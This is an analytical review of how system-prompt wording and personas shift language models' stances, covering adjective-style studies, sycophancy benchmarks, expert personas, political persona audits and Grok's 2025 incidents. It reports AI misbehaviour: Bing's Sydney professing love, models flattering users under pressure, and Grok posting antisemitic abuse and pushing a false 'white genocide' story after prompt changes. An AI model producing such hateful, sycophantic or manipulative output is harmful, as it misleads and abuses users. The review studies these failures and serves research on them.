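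Goffman's distinction helps separate two effects of a framing line. A request for plain speaking concerns the author's work of choosing words. If the assistant's evaluative commitments also change, the position has changed even though nobody responsible for the product chose a new one. Human performers can usually keep wording and position separate. A comedian can imitate a ranting commentator all evening without adopting his opinions, and the audience understands this. Models may sometimes do something similar, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model playing Darwin barely changed its internal representation of what is true. But a user who can't see the system prompt may not know there is a performance.

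### Applying the theory to language models

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, propose that linguistic anthropologists and AI researchers study together how models represent the links between language and culture, and suggest indexing as one of three main topics. Their example is a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Roose wrote in casual lower case, repeatedly offered friendship and asked about Sydney's secret wishes. Sydney added emojis to almost every reply and eventually declared its love for Roose.

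Roose wrote that Sydney's declaration of love came out of nowhere. Jones and colleagues argue that it suited a conversation in which one side kept asking for intimacy and secrets. Sydney then picked up other habits from the way lovers talk, such as repeating the other person's phrasing. When Roose mentioned "love-bombing", a term for manipulating someone with affection, Sydney replied that it wanted to "love-learn" him instead.

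On this reading, a stance of intimacy brought a whole way of speaking with it, but the evidence is weak. Jones and colleagues chose a conversation that was already famous for its strangeness, and they had no comparison in which Roose asked the same questions without offering friendship. Sydney had also repeated Roose's phrasing from the beginning, long before it mentioned love, so the repetition is a poor sign of a new way of speaking. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations remain conjecture without a way to inspect the network.

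Zhou and colleagues use the theory of indexing to criticise research that tries to teach models about culture. Many projects collect online statements about what a group believes and treat them as facts about the group. Zhou and colleagues argue that these statements mainly show what the writers think of the group, so a system that learns from them learns stereotypes. The stereotypes may also be out of date. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or universities.

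The criticism applies only in part to framing lines, because a model's training text includes writing by outspoken commentators as well as writing about them. If the writing about them has more influence, "You tell it like it is" should produce a caricature that is more hostile to experts than the commentators are. Bell found similar exaggeration in referee design, when singers imitated accents they knew poorly. D'Onofrio's listeners may also have expected exaggeration, since the Valley Girl label mattered most for the most extreme vowels, which D'Onofrio attributes to parody. A researcher could test models for exaggeration by comparing the answers they give after the framing line with the published opinions of real commentators.

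### A speaker without social aims

One objection is that the theory describes people, who take stances to win approval, claim authority or keep their distance. A language model has no friends to side with and no reputation to protect. Zhou and colleagues give an example from a podcast script that Google's NotebookLM generated, in which a host mentions old films that "your grandma might watch". A human presenter could use the remark to share a family memory and build rapport, but the remark fails to do this in the generated script because the model has no grandmother.

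Jones and colleagues accept that models cannot have relationships in the ordinary human sense, but they point out that a model can still use features that have social meaning for its users. A model may also learn the links between blunt wording, a stance and a kind of commentator from the text people write, and reproduce them without any of the aims that gave rise to them. People may sometimes do something similar. The New Zealand women who saw "Australian" on their answer sheets had nothing obvious to gain by reporting Australian vowels, especially from a speaker they took to be a New Zealander.

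The reply gives up much of what the theory explains. Aims help to explain why people take a stance on one occasion and drop it on another. A blunt commentator may be gentle at a funeral, or defend a health agency out of loyalty to a friend who works there. With only the associations, the theory can predict a typical commentator's opinion but does little to explain such exceptions. It also loses part of Du Bois's triangle, because a model without social aims isn't trying to side with anyone, even if readers see its answer as siding with one group against another. Post-training complicates this somewhat, since a learned habit of agreeing with users can work much like a wish for approval.

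The sociolinguistic explanation also becomes harder to distinguish from the training-data one, since both now rely on associations in text. It can still differ by predicting that the associations that matter most are those a community has noticed and talks about. The Detroit experiment suggests a way to test this. A researcher would need an opinion that blunt and tactful writers express equally often but that the public attributes mainly to blunt ones. If "You tell it like it is" made a model more likely to express that opinion, the cause would probably be the stereotype of blunt people rather than their own writing.

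## One adjective in the prompt

The smallest framing instruction that researchers have studied systematically is a single adjective, in a sentence such as "Please be concise in your response". Cho and colleagues took their adjectives from 127 papers on conversational agents. The papers described 342 agents, just over half of which had only one style word in their prompts. Cho and colleagues dropped rare words and merged similar ones, which left twelve: concise, efficient, detailed, expert, helpful, impartial, polite, friendly, empathetic, engaging, curious and outgoing.

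Each test began with the opening message of a conversation. Half of the 200 openings were requests to a chatbot for practical help, such as a Python function, and half were lines from everyday dialogues, such as "It's all over. I'm bankrupt." The replies came from GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. The published dataset, CASSE, holds 12,200 messages. Each opening has 61, made up of five replies for each adjective and one neutral reply to a prompt that named only the topic.

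A judge model, again Qwen3-8B, then compared each styled reply with the neutral one and chose which was more expert, more polite and so on, with no ties allowed. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chose the styled reply. A rate of 50 per cent means the adjective made no difference to that trait, and a lower rate means it weakened the trait. Twelve adjectives and twelve judged traits give a table of 144 win rates. These rates measure how consistently an adjective shifts a trait, but not by how much. If "concise" made every reply look slightly less expert, a perfect judge would give it a win rate of zero for expertise.

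Most adjectives strengthened the trait they named, but some also weakened others. "Concise" cut the win rate to 23.2 per cent for helpfulness and 25.6 per cent for expertise. In everyday conversations with Qwen3-8B, "engaging" made replies more engaging 98 per cent of the time, but the judge found them more impartial than the neutral reply only 30 per cent of the time. Cho and colleagues picked out this pair of traits and four others because the side effects were strong and surprising, so the typical side effect is probably smaller. Side effects were generally stronger in everyday conversation than in practical tasks, where GPT-5-mini showed only weak ones.

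### Asking for the lost trait as well

An obvious remedy is to ask for both traits. Cho and colleagues tried this and also tried steering, which adds an activation direction for the lost trait while the model runs. Each cell below gives the win rate for the requested trait, then the win rate for the lost one.

| Requested trait, lost trait | One adjective | Both adjectives | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
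| Concise, expert (Llama 3) | 81 / 28 | 48 / 71 | 37 / 66 |
| Efficient, helpful (Llama 3) | 53 / 29 | 39 / 95 | 32 / 94 |
| Curious, empathetic (Llama 3) | 82 / 44 | 93 / 88 | 94 / 82 |
| Engaging, impartial (Qwen3) | 98 / 30 | 99 / 48 | 95 / 47 |
| Polite, efficient (Qwen3) | 70 / 44 | 98 / 64 | 96 / 46 |

Both methods usually restored the lost trait, but the tradeoffs varied. Llama 3 could be more curious and more empathetic at once, but it could not be both concise and expert. When the prompt asked for both, the win rates were almost identical to those for "expert" alone. Reversing the order of the adjectives didn't remove the conflict.

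The steering results are harder to interpret. According to the main text, the steered model still had the original adjective in its prompt, but according to an appendix, the prompt was neutral. If the appendix is right, Llama 3 had no instruction to be concise, so the fall to 37 per cent is unremarkable. The expertise direction also came from comparing expert replies with neutral ones, and expert replies were usually longer, so adding that direction may have lengthened the reply too.

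### How much is length?

Reply length could explain much of the table. Replies to "concise" and "efficient" were longer than the neutral reply in fewer than 21 per cent of comparisons, while replies to "expert", "detailed" and "outgoing" were typically longer in more than 70 per cent. A judge may prefer longer replies, in which case "concise" would lose on expertise even if it removed only padding.

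Asking for expertise raised the win rate for efficiency to 66 per cent, but asking for efficiency lowered the win rate for expertise to below 40. A judge that favoured longer replies whatever the question would produce both results, though Cho and colleagues suggest instead that expertise naturally includes efficiency, while forced efficiency sacrifices depth. A preference for length might also explain why, with Llama 3, the judge preferred the "helpful" replies for efficiency 59 per cent of the time and the "efficient" ones only 53 per cent.

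Some other judge models favour longer replies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that compares judge models with human raters in several languages, found that when people rated two replies as equal but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer one 68.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured length much more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B, an older relative of the judge in the adjective study, favoured it slightly less than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. All five judges it tested could recognise the more complete answer, and one, Claude, marked the padded answers down. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the judge in the adjective study favours length.

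Human readers might have given similar verdicts. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If people react to length this way, a concise assistant would seem less expert to users, even if it knew just as much.

Length limits can also harm the work itself. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one of these tests showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and the company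 withdrew the line after four days. The line didn't describe any kind of speaker, so its effect looks more like a direct result of brevity than a change of persona.

However, length cannot explain everything in the adjective study. "Engaging" made replies longer in 74.6 per cent of comparisons, yet the judge found them less impartial, when a simple preference for long replies should have had the opposite effect. "Concise" and "efficient" shortened replies about equally often, but "concise" reduced helpfulness more (23.2 against 33.8 per cent). This second comparison is weaker evidence, because "concise" may have shortened each reply by more. A better test would replace the adjective with a word limit that produces replies of the same length. If "concise" still reduced expertise more than the word limit did, the word itself would have to be responsible for the difference.

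### Associations in the judge

If a judge model scores a concise reply as less expert, either the model that wrote the reply or the judge may associate concision with less expertise. A judge that associates short, plain sentences with ignorance would report a side effect even if the writing model had only made its sentences shorter and plainer. Similarly, listeners in the Detroit vowel experiment reported hearing the same recording differently when its label changed.

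Judge models often confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on them. They also show a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects every separate score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays on several criteria. Scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the halo effect. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was larger in the models than in trained human graders.

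Cho and colleagues asked about each trait separately, which should have limited the problem, but some of their results still look like a halo effect. For example, asking for empathy raised the win rate for impartiality to 57.6 per cent, and they suggest that the judge may have mistaken attentive listening for a lack of bias. The study had no real users to check such judgments against. Its table is therefore good evidence of how one small model rates styled replies, but weaker evidence of what the adjectives changed in the models that wrote them.

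### Accuracy at the expense of sympathy

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight newer assistants on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sent five messages and often pressed for agreement. In one, a team lead is upset that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects it was deliberate, and wants help with a complaint. An assistant that gives in and calls the delay deliberate without new evidence fails on sycophancy, which also covers undeserved praise. An assistant that edits the complaint but never acknowledges the user's frustration fails on what Pulipaka and colleagues call calibrated validation. It also fails if it distorts what the user said or overrides the user's decision. A judge model scored the responses, and it agreed with human labels at least as closely as the human labellers agreed with one another.

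The assistants worked under either an ordinary consumer prompt or a long "factual" prompt that put accuracy first. The table gives the percentage of conversations that failed under each.

| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary | Sycophancy, factual | Validation, ordinary | Validation, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 41.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
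| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 15.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 40.0 |

In all eight models, the factual prompt sharply reduced sycophancy but increased validation failures. The increase was statistically significant in five: Gemini, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-6-Astra, Claude and Grok. About half of the validation failures under this prompt were severe, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild.

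Part of this was compliance with the factual prompt, which told the assistant that it could note a feeling the user reported but do "nothing more". Ignoring or distorting the feeling goes further than that. The share of validation scenarios in which an assistant misrepresented what the user had shared rose from 2 to 15 per cent on average.

To check whether their wording was responsible, Pulipaka and colleagues tested a three-sentence prompt on four of the models and 200 of the scenarios. The prompt contained instructions to say only what the evidence supports, hold a position under pressure, keep replies short and give no unearned reassurance, but no instruction to ignore feelings. Validation failures rose from 6 to 40 per cent for Gemini, from 1 to 27 for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 28 to 50 for Grok. The rise for DeepSeek, from 6 to 13, was not significant. A somewhat longer prompt that explicitly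 allowed warmth produced no rise for Grok or DeepSeek, but failures still reached 32 per cent for Gemini and 16 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

So the effect does not depend on one long prompt. But the ordinary prompt was far from neutral, because it described the assistant as a warm "AI friend" who makes the user feel heard. Both shorter prompts dropped that description, so some of the coldness may come from removing the request for warmth rather than adding one for accuracy. Both also asked for short replies, which leave less room for sympathy.

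Accuracy and sympathy are easier to combine than concision and expertise. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote another prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four models. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, and no model failed more than two of the 110 validation scenarios. They had tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. Sycophancy was still 5 to 18 percentage points lower with the factual prompt, which suggests that a smaller trade-off remains.

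### Experts who know less

Calling the model an expert has mixed effects too. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six models, most of them small. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores open-ended answers out of 10, long expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. On one test, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent.

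On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent with no persona to 68.0 with a very short one and 66.3 with a long one. These questions have fixed answers, so a judge's taste cannot explain the drop. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. They think the science persona added no knowledge and only produced a format that the judge liked.

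The detailed results give some reason to doubt that the model was acting out a particular expert. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.4 to 46.3 per cent on MMLU with a persona matched to the subject, and to 49.1 on average across all 12 personas, so the choice of persona made little difference. In social science it scored 21.8 per cent with the matched persona, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Worse recall alone would not usually push a score below chance, so the persona may have disrupted how the model gave its answers.

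Other evidence suggests that the word "expert" mainly changes how a model writes. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles made answers deeper but less clear and direct, with more caveats and specialist terms. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while personas such as a layperson or a toddler often reduced it. Playing a role can lead a model to withhold what it knows, but it cannot give the model new knowledge.

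### Social meaning or trade-off

Traits clearly change together, but they can do so for different reasons. A model struggles to be both brief and deep because the two compete for the same words, which needs no social explanation. Indexing, where a trait is associated with a kind of speaker, is a more plausible explanation for the tension between "engaging" and "impartial". A lively reply can be balanced, but many of the lively speakers people know, such as columnists and salespeople, take sides. A trade-off could also explain this tension, because taking a side is an easy way to hold someone's attention.

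The word "impartial" also hints at social meaning. With Llama 3, Cho and colleagues found that it strengthened most other traits in practical tasks and weakened most of them in everyday conversation. This fits Eckert's idea that which of a feature's meanings stands out depends on the situation. Neutrality sounds competent when the question is about chemistry, but cold when the person asking has just gone bankrupt. However, a trade-off between neutrality and comfort could produce the same pattern, because a neutral reply to the bankrupt person leaves out comfort that the chemistry student never needed.

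The accuracy prompts offer less support for the social meaning explanation. If wording signals a kind of speaker, rewording a prompt should change its side effects, and adding permission to be warm did reduce them. But Pulipaka and colleagues found that the loss of validation depended more on the model than on the wording. All three accuracy prompts made Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol significantly colder, and none had a significant effect on DeepSeek. An association shared by a whole community of speakers should appear in every model trained on their writing, unless the developers' later training strengthened it in some models and weakened it in others.

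## Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic abuse on X for much of a day. xAI blamed three lines in the system prompt, one of which began "You tell it like it is". If xAI was right, a few lines mostly about manner changed what the model approved of and which subjects it raised. The evidence is much harder to interpret than in the adjective studies, because xAI changed several things within a few days and never published the full prompt or detailed results of its tests.

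### From the update to the apology

People on X can tag the @grok account under a post, and Grok replies in public, usually in under 450 characters. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and on Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over that holiday weekend xAI changed the instructions it publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Sources differ slightly on the date. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the change was in place by 6 July, while *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a programmer who dated it to Monday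 7 July.

A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said an update to the software around the model had accidentally brought back some discarded instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours, which would be until about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

The notorious posts date from 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had insulted the children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok wrote that people with such surnames kept turning up in far-left activism. It added a catchphrase that antisemites use about Jewish names. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok recommended Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and later described the name as "pure satire", according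 to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

By around 3 p.m. Pacific time, Grok was disowning the posts. xAI began deleting them, paused Grok's replies that evening and removed the published line about politically incorrect claims. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He also replaced Grok 3 that day with Grok 4, whose launch xAI had planned before the incident. xAI published its apology, with the list of three lines, on 12 July.

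### Two sets of lines

News reports sometimes treat the two changes as one, although the prompts were different texts and the evidence about each is different. For example, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* describes the faulty prompt partly in the words of the published one.

| | Lines published on GitHub | Lines that xAI blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Assume that subjective views in the media are biased; make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Tell it like it is; reflect the post's tone; reply "just like a human" |
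| In use | From 6 or 7 July; withdrawn after the posts and later restored | For 16 hours from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July |
| Public at the time? | Yes | No |
| Evidence of their effect | Users' examples and a test by the *New York Times* | xAI's own experiments |

The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the blamed line about telling it like it is does not appear in the history of the prompts xAI published on GitHub. Outsiders who relied on that history for Grok's instructions would have missed it.

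Users' complaints about a political tilt are mainly evidence about the effect of the published lines. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article attributes the tilt to the published change, but the article appeared about nine hours after the second update went live, so its date alone doesn't rule out the blamed lines as a cause.

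The evidence that the blamed lines caused the abuse comes from xAI, which said that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, a tester removes one part of a system and reruns the same inputs to see what changes. Anthropic's engineers used the same method when they removed lines from Claude Code's prompt. It is much better than guessing from dates. But xAI did not publish the posts it used, the number of runs, or how often each version of the prompt produced abuse, and it did not say whether each of the three lines had an effect alone. The company also had an interest in the answer, because blaming discarded code drew attention away from the model and from published lines that matched Musk's own complaints.

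Both sets of lines were apparently in force on 8 July, so even a well-run ablation would not show whether one line was enough to cause the abuse by itself. If removing the line about telling it like it is stopped the abuse, that line was necessary in that prompt, but it might have been harmless without the published lines.

There is a little more evidence about the effect of the published line on politically incorrect claims without the blamed lines. It was back in use without them by 15 July at the latest, and The Decoder reports no second wave of praise for Hitler. So the published line was probably not enough to cause the abuse on its own. The evidence is only suggestive, because by then xAI had also changed the model and rebuilt the software around it.

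### What the blamed lines ask for

The line about bluntness follows "You tell it like it is" with a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which identifies the speaker's opponents. A bare request for plain speaking would have left the model to infer them. Some hostility towards progressive users was therefore compliance with the line, but the antisemitism was not, because the line mentions neither Jews nor Hitler, and plenty of people who dislike political correctness would find the posts disgusting.

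Another line instructed Grok to match its audience: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." People often do this kind of audience design without thinking, but Grok was ordered to do it. New Zealand's newsreaders could change their pronunciation without changing the news. A written reply has no accent, so a model can reflect a post only through its choice of words, and it is hard to copy the tone of a hateful post without copying some of the hatred. xAI reported that Grok had prioritized following earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly or refusing.

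The remaining line, which begins "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", sets a conversational role and bars Grok from repeating information in the post. People who reply to strangers on X rarely sound like a careful assistant, so the words "just like a human" may pull the model away from the Assistant. "Engaging" is also a problem, because it was one of the adjectives that made replies seem less impartial to the judge used by Cho and colleagues. A reply that can't repeat the post has to add something, and in an angry thread the addition may well go further in the same direction.

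xAI's account of what went wrong fits the lines about tone and human replies better than the line about bluntness. It said that Grok had ignored its core values in order to be engaging, and that it had reinforced whatever leanings users brought to the thread. It listed the bluntness line among the culprits but described no effect that belongs to that line in particular. Anyone who cites the incident as proof that asking for bluntness produces bigotry is going beyond what xAI reported.

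The sociolinguistic explanation fits the combination well. Together the lines supply a stance, opponents, an audience and a role in the conversation, which is most of what a person needs to settle on a way of speaking. Grok's posts also had features of a recognised register. The catchphrase is the clearest sign, because no instruction asked for it and it belongs to a particular kind of speaker. However, Grok may have copied it from posts it was reading, which would not require a persona.

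On the training-data explanation, the lines' effect depends on the writing they resemble. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts. If so, the model had seen many replies that were human, engaging and meant to offend the politically correct, some of them written by antisemites. Musk had also asked X users in June for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training, and received falsehoods such as a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. It is unclear whether any of this material had reached the model by July. One test would be to give the same three lines to a model trained on little or nothing from X, which should respond more mildly if this explanation is right.

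The incident neither supports nor undermines the mechanistic explanation. Testing it would require recordings of Grok's activations with and without the lines, and xAI has published none.

### Causes beyond the prompt

Musk partly blamed users in his remark about compliance, as did xAI in much of its statement. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started some of the abuse unprompted, and Engadget also reported Nazi references that nobody had asked for. These unprompted posts are strong evidence against the idea that Grok was merely too eager to please. They are also evidence that the line about matching tone was not the cause, since a model that matches the tone of a mild post should write a mild reply. They are weaker evidence against the line about bluntness, which applied whatever the user had written. Audience design could still explain the posts if Grok was addressing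 an absent group, as in referee design, but that explanation would fit almost any reply.

Posts that Grok retrieved from X may have contributed even where the thread itself was harmless. CBS News reported that Grok appeared to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Several users pointed out that it had misidentified the woman it called Cindy Steinberg. Grok admitted the mistake more than once but kept making antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes later in the same conversation. If the training-data explanation is right, some of this persistence is to be expected, because each abusive reply in the conversation is further evidence of what kind of character is speaking.

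A clearer example of retrieval came within days, after the launch of Grok 4. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked the new model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Text about the earlier incident was enough to make the name reappear, and xAI's explanation does not involve any instruction about tone.

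The model itself may also have caused the abuse. According to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the offending update was probably an early, unannounced release of Grok 4 and that a real fix would require retraining. xAI maintained that the underlying model was not at fault. Within a few days, xAI removed the lines, said it had started blocking hate speech before Grok posted, and switched models, so the end of the abuse doesn't show whether the lines or the model caused it.

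Operators often ask other models to be blunt, and no other major assistant is known to have responded like this. The accuracy prompts that Pulipaka and colleagues tested made several assistants, including a later Grok, less sympathetic. But those prompts named no political opponents, and the assistants were not replying in the middle of a public quarrel. The comparison therefore suggests that a request for firmness is not enough to produce such a response, but it doesn't rule out the particular combination of instructions that xAI used as a cause. The evidence as a whole doesn't identify one line as responsible. The instructions probably weakened Grok's restraint, while X, through training or retrieval, supplied much of what it then wrote.

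### Forty-one political questions

The *New York Times* tested the published lines more systematically. Its reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated older versions of Grok by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. Every version received the same questions without an angry thread attached, so a hostile user could not have caused the differences.

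One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when given the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times*, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). That leaves at most about six of the 41 answers roughly where they had been.

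Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts pushed Grok's answers well to the left, and that this reversed within days. At least one answer on a social issue moved sharply right. On 8 July, Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite". On 11 July, with a new instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

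Some of Grok's rightward shift came from following its instructions. An instruction to distrust the media and make politically incorrect claims is fairly directly relevant to a question about political violence. It doesn't cover the economy, so the shift on that topic is more likely to be spillover.

The leftward movement is harder to explain. If the prompt had simply made Grok answer like a conservative commentator, its answers on abortion and discrimination should also have moved right. A libertarian who distrusts all authority might hold right-wing views on the economy and left-wing views on abortion, but this fits the answers on discrimination less well. Alternatively, post-training may have made Grok's answers on social issues harder to shift than its answers on the economy, which could explain why some answers did not change, but not why others moved left.

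Prompts seem to account for much of the political slant. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. But comparing old prompts isolates their effect only if the same model answers throughout, and xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in the middle of this period. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that answers about abortion varied significantly between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, with the later model more likely to give conservative answers. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended this change or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

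Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked the same model general questions under both the real system prompt of Grok 4 and a version they had biased towards a conservative Christian worldview. Their method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each prompt, and checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would produce. It detected a difference in all 37 comparisons between the two prompts and in none of the 13 comparisons of the original prompt with itself.

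So a change of worldview still affects the answers even when it is made within a long commercial prompt. This result is weaker evidence about stance than the *Times* comparison, because the method detects that answers differ but not which way they moved, and even a typing error in the prompt can produce a detectable difference. Kröger and Barkett also tested only one change to the prompt, which explicitly named a worldview, as the prompts in controlled studies of political personas do.

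### A prompt that named a topic

An incident in May 2025 had already shown how a prompt can change what a model brings up. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking Grok for a player's statistics. Grok gave a figure, then immediately began discussing attacks on farmers. Its reply to a post about another player's pay did not mention baseball.

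Two AI researchers who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the system prompt was the cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta reasoned that a subtler change to the model itself would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also considered another possible cause, a badly judged round of extra training in which a model learns a new pattern and applies it everywhere.

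On 15 May, xAI confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub from then on, so outsiders could read one of the two sets of lines in July. It never released the altered prompt from May.

The only known wording of the instruction comes from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, shared a conversation in which Grok gave what it said was the exact text, and Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reprints it. The text tells Grok to accept the "white genocide" story as real and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source on its own instructions, because language models often make things up. The text matches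 xAI's description and the odd replies, but Grok could have pieced it together from posts about the incident. In a different conversation, it cited users' posts and media reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it.

If the wording is roughly right, Grok was following an instruction to raise the topic when it mentioned South Africa in a reply about baseball. The May incident therefore isn't evidence of whether an instruction about manner can also change the topic. The July incident is better evidence on that question because none of the known instructions mentioned Jewish surnames, although the troll account and retrieved posts could have suggested the subject.

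In May, the prompt also changed Grok's choice of topic more than its opinion. Grok was allegedly told to treat the genocide story as real, but its reply to the baseball podcast called the claims debated, cited official data against them, and said there was no conclusive evidence for them.

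## Assigned personas: political believers and Voldemort

Outsiders never saw the full prompts behind Grok's behaviour in 2025. Researchers who write a persona themselves know exactly what they told the model. By asking the same questions with and without the persona, they can check whether a model that speaks as a certain person also takes on that person's values.

### Twelve political believers

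In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, a quiz of 70 political statements. For each statement, the models had to pick one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The quiz converts these answers into scores on four scales: economic (left to market), diplomatic (world to nation), government (liberty to authority) and society (progress to tradition). Each model took the quiz ten times with no persona and ten times with each of 12 personas, for a total of 63,700 answers.

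The personas were economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each at three strengths. The most extreme economically left persona, for example, regards all wealth as theft. Each description was 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe".

The persona accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 93 per cent in society scores. The choice of model accounted for only 2.5 and 0.7 per cent. Most of the rest, about 8 and 5 per cent, came from models responding differently to the same persona.

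These percentages are easy to over-interpret because they depend on what the experimenters chose to vary. Twelve mild, centrist personas would have produced a much smaller persona share from the same models. Bućan and colleagues accept this, because they wrote their personas to span the political range. They argue that the small model share is still meaningful, since models whose answers stayed the same across personas would have raised it. That is only partly right, because extreme personas increase the total variation, which makes any fixed difference between models a smaller percentage of it.

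Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that rewording an instruction had little effect on models' political answers. They gave seven models three political questionnaires, changing only the instructions before the questions, which they worded in ten ways with the same meaning. Differences between models accounted for 90 to 98 per cent of the variation, and the wording for less than 2 per cent. The two studies are compatible because models have default political positions that persist when an instruction is reworded, but that a paragraph of ideology can override.

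Little of this is spillover, because a model that has just read that all wealth is theft and then endorses higher taxes is following its instructions. The format also encourages large shifts, because a model with mixed views still has to choose a label. The models chose the neutral answer 38 per cent of the time without a persona, but only 2 per cent of the time under the most extreme left-wing persona. Prompt length doesn't seem to cause the shifts. A 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek, the one model that received it, by about 4 points on the quiz's 100-point scales, while the four extreme personas moved it by an average of 38 points.

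Political personas are much less visible in ordinary conversation. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned political and other personas to five open models and compared their questionnaire answers with their essays, social media posts and chat. Political views rarely came up when the models answered questions about topics such as their taste in music. In chat, the models did not express their assigned traits significantly more consistently than unassigned ones.

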